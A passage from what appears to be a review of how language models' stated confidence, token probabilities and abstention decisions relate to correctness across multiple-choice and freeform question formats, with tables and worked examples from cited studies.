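| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.53 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 64% | 0.74 | 0.59 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
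| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 65% | 0.73 | 0.56 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10 | 29% | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 | 49% | 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 0.73 | 0.62 | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10 | 43% | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

In all eight rows, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than the labels did. The gap for stated confidence was positive in every row, with a median of 0.13, while the gap for token probability was usually close to zero.

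On average, stated confidence and token probability predicted abstention about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73. Stated confidence was much worse at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.71 for token probability. This was the main reason stated confidence had a larger gap between predicting abstention and predicting correctness for these models.

Numeric ratings were less consistent, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.50 and 0.68 and a gap between −0.05 and +0.25. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 usable responses, so its ratings could hardly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The labels and the numbers also ranked the same answers quite differently, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.51, so a result for one kind of stated confidence may not hold for another.

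The gap did not depend on the cautious wording of the abstention prompt. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the labels still had a gap of more than 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. In an earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, which listed abstention as a fifth option beside the four answers, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention after the researchers accounted for token probability.

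### Reasoning models in all four formats

The next table gives the reasoning models' AUROC for correctness, using the ten labels.

| Model | SimpleQA (4 options) | MMLU-Pro (10) | SuperGPQA (4 to 10) | Humanity's Last Exam (freeform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 Think | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
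| Average AUROC | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Average accuracy | 78% | 87% | 62% | 17% |

Discrimination was modest in all four formats. Average AUROC varied by only 0.08 across them, while average accuracy ranged from 17% to 87%. The order of the formats by AUROC also differed between models. GPT-oss had its highest AUROC on MMLU-Pro and its lowest on the freeform exam, where Kimi had its highest.

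ECE varied far more, from an average of 0.06 on MMLU-Pro to 0.56 on Humanity's Last Exam. Much of this variation is due to difficulty. Gemini scored 94% on MMLU-Pro and 32% on the exam. If it had chosen "Almost certain" every time, its ECE would have been 0.01 on MMLU-Pro and 0.63 on the exam. Its actual ECE was 0.01 on MMLU-Pro and 0.48 on the exam, so it did state lower confidence on the exam, but not nearly low enough to match its accuracy.

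The decision-truth gaps for the same ratings were as follows.

| Model | SimpleQA | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.16 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 |
| Kimi K2 Think | +0.13 | +0.18 | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| GPT-oss-120B | +0.08 | +0.19 | +0.17 | +0.25 |

The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16, and in 13 of them the 95% interval was above zero. The finding therefore holds in more than one format. Some of the individual figures are weak, though, because several models rarely abstained. Kimi, for example, withheld only about 18 answers on MMLU-Pro.

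Kumaran had token probabilities for seven of the 16 combinations. In those seven, stated confidence predicted abstention much better than token probability did, with average AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.59. In the non-reasoning models, the two were nearly equal. This difference may come from a problem with the token probabilities rather than a change in stated confidence.

### Token probability after reasoning

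A model's reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the model gives its formal answer. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be C", the next option letter is almost certain to be C, even if the reasoning is unsound. The letter's probability therefore mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the preceding text, and much less whether it is right.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, compared direct and step-by-step answers from seven models on MMLU. Reasoning step by step raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and raised it more when the letter was wrong. The researchers then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both ways, which kept its accuracy the same. ECE still rose for all seven models. For example, it rose from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

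Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning also worsened discrimination in models that take images as well as text. Reasoning generally raised accuracy but made the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The loss was greater in a model trained to reason than in one that was only prompted to. Sampling agreement stayed about as good or improved, so it might have been a better comparison for Kumaran's reasoning models.

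Kumaran's own data contain a useful comparison, because Qwen3 235B took two of the tests both with and without reasoning.

| Test | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | No | 65% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| SimpleQA | Yes | 81% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 43% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 87% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

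With reasoning, the AUROC of token probability fell almost to chance, while that of stated confidence hardly changed. The fall in ECE agrees with *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. Some of Qwen's improvement may come from its higher accuracy. Even if it had always chosen "Almost certain", its ECE on MMLU-Pro would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.08.

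Kumaran tried to get around the problem by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. On SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, the top option already had an average probability above 99% by that point, so the cut came too late. The cut seems to have come too early on SuperGPQA, where Gemini's top option averaged about 9% and AUROC was about 0.52. If the probabilities had been normalised over the ten options, the top option would have averaged at least 10%, so most of the probability had probably gone to tokens other than option letters. Kumaran therefore used the end of the reasoning for SuperGPQA, where the top option averaged 71% and AUROC rose to 0.58.

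The wording of the added request could also matter. It did in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, where the effect of the prompt also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Those models answered without reasoning, so we don't know how large the effect would be partway through reasoning.

### A noisy estimate or a disposition to commit?

Kumaran considers two explanations for the gap. The first is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right, and the model abstains when the estimate falls below a cut-off. The example of the 100 answers showed that this is enough to produce a gap. The second is that stated confidence also contains a separate disposition to commit to an answer, unrelated to whether the answer is right.

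To choose between them, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence behind an answer. For each non-reasoning model and test, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from token probability. The residual is how far a rating lies above or below that line. Kumaran argues that if ratings are only noisy estimates, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention, but that if ratings also contain a disposition to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

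For the ten labels, the residual left after removing token probability from stated confidence had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the residual still predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit more than correctness.

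The test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because noise can predict abstention too. Suppose half of a model's answers have an 80% chance of being right, given the evidence, and the other half have a 40% chance. The model's estimate is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, whether or not the answer is right. It abstains when the estimate is below 50%.

| Evidence | Error | Stated confidence | Decision |
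|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +20 | 100% | Commit |
| 80% | −20 | 60% | Commit |
| 40% | +20 | 60% | Commit |
| 40% | −20 | 20% | Abstain |

After the evidence is removed, only the errors in the model's estimates remain. These errors have an AUROC of 0.5 for correctness but 0.83 for abstention, because every answer the model withheld had an estimate that was too low. Kumaran attributes this pattern to a disposition to commit, yet the model only made a noisy estimate and applied a cut-off. The test can rule out noise that affects the rating but not the decision, though it can't rule out an error that affects both.

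Such an error would have to be systematic, since the model gave its rating and made its decision in separate calls and didn't see the rating when it decided. For example, a familiar name might make a wrong answer look right both times. The calls were also similar, since both showed the model its previous answer and asked it to judge that answer, whereas the token probability came from the original answer. Changing the stated penalty for a mistake when asking for confidence could separate the explanations. If the rating reflects readiness to commit, it should fall as the penalty rises, but if it estimates correctness, it should stay the same.

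Coarse ratings are also a problem because when two answers have the same rating, the one with the higher token probability has the lower residual. Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme case, since nearly all of them are 100. The residual had an AUROC of 0.22 for correctness and 0.18 for abstention, close to 1 minus token probability's 0.80 and 0.82. Kumaran flags these ratings as unusable, but ties among the ten labels should have a similar, milder effect. This weakens the argument that residuals at or below chance show a lack of information about correctness.

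A separate regression better supports that claim. When Kumaran used labels, numbers and token probability together to predict correctness, the labels alone accounted for 0.2% to 13% of the combined predictive power, compared with 42% to 87% for token probability. Stated confidence therefore seems to add little information about correctness in non-reasoning models.

### How good a stand-in is token probability?

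The argument also holds only if token probability reflects the evidence behind an answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models choose between two answers, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger difference were more often right.

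They also tested signal detection theory's prediction that, as the correct choice becomes more obvious, confidence rises for right answers but falls for wrong ones. The theory predicts this because a mistake on an easy image happens only when the internal evidence slightly favors the wrong choice. The open model Qwen2.5 7B showed this pattern. In complex visual reasoning, the logit difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern was absent. The case for treating token probability as evidence is therefore strongest for simple two-way choices, which Kumaran's four test sets don't include.

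It is weakest for the reasoning models. For those models, Kumaran removed both correctness and token probability from the ratings and measured how much of the ratings' ability to predict abstention remained.

| Model and test | AUROC of token probability for abstention | Predictive power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, SimpleQA | 0.67 | 36% |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 78% |
| Gemini, SuperGPQA | 0.62 | 87% |
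| Gemini, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 95% |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 84% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 0.51 | 90% |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.52 | 98% |

The median is 87%, but this is weaker evidence for a separate disposition than it looks. The most remained where token probability was close to useless as a predictor, and removing such a predictor changes little under either explanation. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of these seven combinations, so the claim that it adds little information about correctness doesn't carry over to reasoning models.

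Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it answered. This activity predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Altering the activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. This supports a causal link between stated confidence and abstention, but doesn't show whether the signal they share is a disposition or a mistaken estimate.

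### Why the study can't isolate the effect of format

Each format has its own test set, so format changes together with subject and difficulty. Accuracy ranged from 7% for GPT-oss on Humanity's Last Exam to 94% for Gemini on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro and the SuperGPQA subset have almost the same format, but their average AUROC differed by 0.05, well over half of the full range across the four sets. Differences in difficulty or subject could therefore produce the whole range.

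In one of the paper's regressions, the format of the confidence rating (labelled or numeric) had no significant effect. The paper calls this variable "format", but it is not the format of the answer. The regression also includes a term for each test set. After adjustment for how well stated confidence predicted correctness, its AUROC for predicting abstention was the same on MMLU-Pro as on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.05 higher on SimpleQA and 0.09 higher on SuperGPQA. The 95% intervals for all three differences include zero, but they are wide enough to allow differences of 0.10 to 0.20. Even a clear difference between test sets would not show which of their features caused it.

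Although the SimpleQA questions had four options, many were in effect a choice between two, because the non-reasoning models' wrong answers were the option written to resemble the right answer 76% to 84% of the time. Lucky guesses also widen the gap, but they probably don't explain most of it. By the formula from the section on the number of options, they could account for about 0.02 of the non-reasoning models' average gap of 0.18 on SimpleQA if guesses were spread evenly over the four options, or about 0.07 if models mostly guessed between the right answer and the similar one.

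Only 285 of GPT-oss's 500 freeform responses and 302 of Kimi's were usable, and the unusable ones may not have been a random sample. GPT-oss had about 20 right answers, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was 0.44 to 0.74. If the grader accepted 1% of GPT-oss's wrong answers, about three of those 20 would actually be wrong.

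## What happens when the same questions are asked in different formats?

Kumaran's four test sets differed in subject and difficulty as well as in format. A matched design removes those differences by asking the same questions with and without options. Researchers then compare accuracy, calibration and discrimination between the two formats. They can write wrong options for freeform questions or delete the options from multiple-choice ones.

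### What a matched comparison leaves uncontrolled

Listing options changes the task in three ways, even when the question stays the same. To answer the Rosenblatt Award question freely, a model has to recall Michio Sugeno's name, but with options it only has to recognise it. It can also guess from the list. The wrong options, or distractors, also give it hints. In Kumaran's version, for example, two of the four options are Japanese names.

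The lucky-guess model from the section on the number of options predicts how much guessing should add. If a model gets a share f of the questions right in freeform and keeps those answers when it sees k options, its accuracy becomes

f + (1 − f)/k.

The next table applies this to a model that states 80% confidence in every answer, whatever the format.

| Freeform accuracy | Accuracy with 4 options | ECE, freeform | ECE, 4 options |
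|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.5% | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.30 | 0.175 |
| 80% | 85% | 0 | 0.05 |

The options improve calibration in the first two rows and worsen it in the third, although the model's confidence stays the same. Lucky guesses also lower AUROC, as explained in the section on the number of options. A matched study is therefore evidence of a further effect of format only if its results go beyond these predictions.

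### Adding options to factual questions

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared freeform answers with four-option answers for nine models on three sets of factual questions. Its headline result is that adding distractors raised accuracy by up to 460%, which is GPT-4o mini's gain relative to its own freeform accuracy. The paper also reports a larger relative gain of 819% for Llama 3 8B.

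Relative gains this large are possible only when a model's freeform accuracy is very low. A gain of 460% multiplies accuracy by 5.6, so freeform accuracy must have been below 18%. For a gain of 819%, it must have been below 11%. Blind guessing among four options would alone produce the first gain if freeform accuracy were about 5%, and the second if it were about 3%. A model that went from 40% to 80% would have a relative gain of only 100%, despite answering 40 more questions correctly out of every 100.

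Options did not always improve calibration: on TriviaQA, they raised ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. This may be the pattern in the last row of the table, since strong models find TriviaQA fairly easy (GPT-5.2 got 85% right in the study by Park and colleagues). A model that is already right most of the time has little overconfidence for lucky guesses to offset. But ECE would also rise if the options raised the models' confidence more than their accuracy, and ECE alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

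*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), an earlier study, reports a seemingly opposite result: models tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions and somewhat underconfident on short-answer ones. But the study used different questions for each format, so subject and difficulty could account for the contrast.

### Letting a model hand over the question

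In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) removed the options from 447 GPQA science questions and used Claude Opus 4 to write plausible wrong options for 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, so that he had both kinds of question with and without options. If a freeform answer did not match the reference exactly, three language models from other companies judged it, and he dropped answers on which they reached no consensus.

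The models first answered all the questions in an ordinary test. They then played what Ackerman calls the Delegate Game, in which they did not state their confidence but chose whether to answer each question or pass it to a teammate. The aim was for the two to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt showed how the teammate had done on 50 earlier questions. A model that can judge which questions it can answer correctly should keep the ones it got right in the first test and delegate the others.

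Ackerman chose this design because a model can produce a plausible confidence rating without using any internal signal. He also asked the models with available token probabilities to rate their confidence directly. These ratings mostly followed surface features, such as a question's topic and length, more closely than the delegation decisions did.

In the first test, average accuracy was 48% with options and 22.8% without. The guessing formula predicts 42% with options, so luck could explain about three-quarters of the difference. The freeform figure leaves out questions that models declined to answer, which probably makes it slightly too high.

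Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, covers 11 models and measures success by accuracy lift, which is how much more accurate a model is on the questions it keeps than on the whole set. In the original formats, eight models had an above-chance lift on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, but only two did on SimpleQA, which is freeform. Several of the models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded when it was converted to multiple-choice, and the models did substantially worse on GPQA when its options were removed.

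Accuracy lift depends partly on how sure a model has to be before it answers, so this result alone doesn't show that models need a list of options to judge what they know. Suppose the model in the first section answers its 60 high-confidence questions and delegates the other 40. It is right on 80% of the questions it answers, compared with 60% overall, so its lift is 20 points. If it answers all 100, its lift is zero, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

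Ackerman measures this tendency with a bias score, where t is the teammate's accuracy:

bias = (share answered but wrong) × t − (share delegated but right) × (1 − t).

"Right" and "wrong" refer to the first test. A positive score means that a model is too ready to answer. With a teammate who is right half the time, the model that keeps 60 questions scores 0.12 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.5 = 0, and the model that answers everything scores 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20.

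According to the interim report, thresholds explain much of the difference between the original GPQA and SimpleQA results. GPT-4o failed because it answered too readily, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet failed because they delegated too readily. Models generally answered science questions too readily, especially without answer options. The report suggests, but doesn't test, that a list of unfamiliar options may make it obvious to a model that it doesn't know the answer.

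Part of the bias comes from the model rather than the format. In the later paper, Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on all four question sets, and the models were significantly too ready to answer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Models also changed answers between the first test and the game, which affected the two formats differently. A model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random from the other three options will be right a third of the time, but a model that has to write a different answer will almost never be right. Fewer freeform answers therefore changed from wrong to right to make up for those that changed from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong hurt DeepSeek's lift on SimpleQA, and they also hurt Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which delegated too much as well.

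To reduce the influence of thresholds, the interim report calculates the correlation between whether the model kept a question and whether it had answered that question correctly in the first test. On this measure, the differences between formats were much smaller. Most models had a significant correlation on every question set, although the highest was only 0.32. The later paper, which tested 17 models and adjusted for surface features, found a maximum correlation of 0.3 and no significant difference between formats (p = 0.08).

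A p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that the formats are equivalent, and lucky guesses can lower the correlation when options are given. Suppose a model knows 22.8% of the answers, keeps 80% of the questions it knows and keeps 40% of those it doesn't. Without options, the correlation between keeping a question and answering it correctly is 0.34. If the model then sees four options and guesses whenever it doesn't know, the correlation falls to 0.21, because it can't tell which guesses will be lucky. Similar scores in both formats could therefore mean that models judged their knowledge better with options. Errors in grading the freeform answers would have lowered the freeform scores too, hiding some of the advantage they get from having no lucky guesses.

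Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made good enough decisions for the team to beat its better member working alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA (multiple-choice) and 8.6 points on SimpleQA (freeform).

### Confidence in a model's own answer

A model's confidence also depends on whether it appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version of the conversation and in the user's message in the other. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether the answer was right, the percentage it stated, and its choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

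The test used MMLU with its four answer options and an open-ended version without them. The table shows how much higher expected calibration error (ECE) and average confidence were when the answer was presented as the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, 4 options | ECE, open-ended | Confidence, 4 options | Confidence, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +0.098 | +0.063 | +15.8 points | +7.5 points |
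| Stated percentage | +0.179 | +0.148 | +18.1 points | +16.5 points |
| Phrase | +0.261 | +0.181 | +26.8 points | +19.6 points |

The bias appeared in both formats, so the list of options can't be its cause. On average, the bias was smaller without options, and ECE rose less in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and measure. When Llama 3.1 8B stated its confidence as a percentage, however, its ECE rose by 0.254 without options and by 0.076 with them.

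The multiple-choice figures measure something different from the ECE in the rest of this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each of the four options in turn, not just the one a model would have picked, so a quarter of the answers were right, and a well-calibrated model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but less so when the answers came from the user.

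These differences come from comparing two ways of presenting an answer within each format, so they don't show whether models are better calibrated with or without options. They do show that a matched study has to keep the presentation constant. If a researcher asked models about their own answers in freeform but showed them the multiple-choice options as suggestions from a user, the change in presentation could shift ECE by 0.1 or 0.2 even if the format had no effect.

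The same bias appeared in GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version, where ECE was 0.077 to 0.113 higher for answers presented as its own.

### Removing the options from MMLU

Changing the format can also change which kind of confidence is best calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 four-option questions from a translated edition of MMLU in each of seven languages. Letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges such as "I think it's probably b", and finally stated percentages.

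They then removed the answer options and repeated the test with instruction-trained models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, comparing token probability with hedges. Both were badly calibrated, but hedges were now slightly better, with an ECE of 0.490 compared with 0.537 for token probability, the reverse of the earlier order.

Terranova and colleagues changed the confidence formula along with the format. They used normalised letter probabilities when the question had options, and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the written answer when it didn't. As the section on obtaining confidence explained, a change of formula like this could produce a difference in ECE by itself, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of format.

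They treated hedges more consistently, but not perfectly. To turn a hedge into a number, they compared it with examples that people had rated, and each example gave its answer as a letter. Sentences with a full written answer may match those examples less well. Their ECE for hedges also spreads each answer over several confidence groups, while token probability puts each answer in one group. They spread the hedged answers because people disagree about what a phrase like "probably" means. A difference of 0.047 is small enough for any of these choices to matter.

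Some MMLU questions also become harder to grade without their options. One asks in what respect the philosopher John Stuart Mill thought pleasures differ, and the listed answer is "quality". The answer "kind" could reasonably be counted as correct too, but a strict grader would reject it. Chandak and colleagues filtered out questions like this one.

### Choosing among 20 secret words

The largest improvements from a list of possible answers come from a test of activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word and would give hints about it but never write it. Each oracle had to name the word from the model's activations alone. There were 20 possible words, and each oracle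 made 6,000 attempts.

In the free-text version, the oracle wrote an answer, and its confidence was the probability of the answer word. In the forced-choice version, the researchers calculated the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer, scaled these to add up to 1 and took the highest.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, 20 words | AUROC, free text | AUROC, 20 words | ECE, free text | ECE, 20 words |
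|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.255 | 0.078 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.835 | 0.936 | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.666 | 0.922 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.905 | 0.959 | 0.151 | 0.131 |

Accuracy and AUROC rose for every oracle. ECE fell for three of them but more than doubled for Gemma 2 9B, which had been very well calibrated in free text. Measuring confidence by agreement among 20 free-text samples gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89, which didn't close the gap. When the oracles wrote their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.53.

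Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between wordings. Almost all wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 40%, the hidden word "blue" 8%, and the other 19 candidates 4% in total. In free text, it writes "secret" and is wrong. If only the 20 candidates count, "blue" has 8/12, or 67%, of the probability, and the oracle is right.

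In the Rosenblatt example, the competing wordings were mostly different forms of the same name, but here they are mostly generic words. The data support the explanation, since forced choice found the secret word in a third to a half of the cases where free text had failed. Even when none of the 20 samples contained the word, forced choice found it about a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for blind guessing.

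This experiment also separates two effects that other matched comparisons combine: getting hints from the listed options and ignoring every answer not on the list. As the paper describes the method, the researchers use the list only when they score the candidates, so the oracle doesn't read the options, and the improvement comes from ignoring the unlisted answers.

Much of forced choice's advantage in AUROC may come from knowing the list of 20 words rather than from a better signal of confidence. Anyone with the list could reject a free-text answer such as "password" without measuring confidence. If 95% of an oracle's wrong free-text answers were off the list, that check alone would have an AUROC of 0.975, higher than forced choice achieved with any oracle. This objection doesn't apply to the gain in accuracy, because rejecting "password" doesn't reveal that the word was "blue".

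The 6,000 attempts are also not fully independent, because they combine 20 words with 100 prompts and three ways of asking the question, and some words were about ten times easier to recover than others. Even so, the ranking of the methods stayed the same in almost every random resample of the words.

### How much of the improvement could be guessing?

The guessing formula makes accuracy comparable across these experiments. The last column of the table shows the effective number of options, assuming that a model gets every question it answered correctly in freeform right in multiple choice too, and guesses on the rest.

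| Comparison | Freeform | With a list | Predicted by blind guessing | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman, average, 4 options | 22.8% | 48% | 42% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B oracle, 20 words | 41.4% | 64.6% | 44% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B oracle, 20 words | 23.4% | 53.3% | 27% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B oracle, 20 words | 21.7% | 59.0% | 26% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B oracle, 20 words | 43.3% | 55.0% | 46% | 4.8 |

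In Ackerman's experiment, a model that ruled out one of the three wrong options and guessed among the remaining three would match the real models' average accuracy. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the models recognised answers they couldn't recall. It also depends on the wrong options, because less plausible ones would have been easier to rule out and raised accuracy further.

Blind guessing explains only a tenth to a quarter of the oracles' gains. To match the oracles, a guesser would have to narrow 20 words down to between two and five, which is impossible without information from the activations.

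The starting point seems to affect calibration more than the list does. Luck probably doesn't explain the Gemma 2 9B oracle's higher ECE, because the researchers recalculated its confidence over the 20 words and luck could add only about 4 points to its accuracy. A study that reports lower ECE with options should therefore also report average confidence in each format, so readers can see whether the model's confidence changed or only its accuracy.

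Guessing lowers AUROC, so it can't explain better discrimination. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, luck alone would have lowered AUROC from 0.84 to about 0.82, but it rose to 0.94. Ackerman's models showed no clear difference between formats, even though luck should have put the multiple-choice versions at a disadvantage. Grading by the probability of the right option, as Yax and colleagues did, would reduce that disadvantage, but this method has no exact equivalent for freeform answers.
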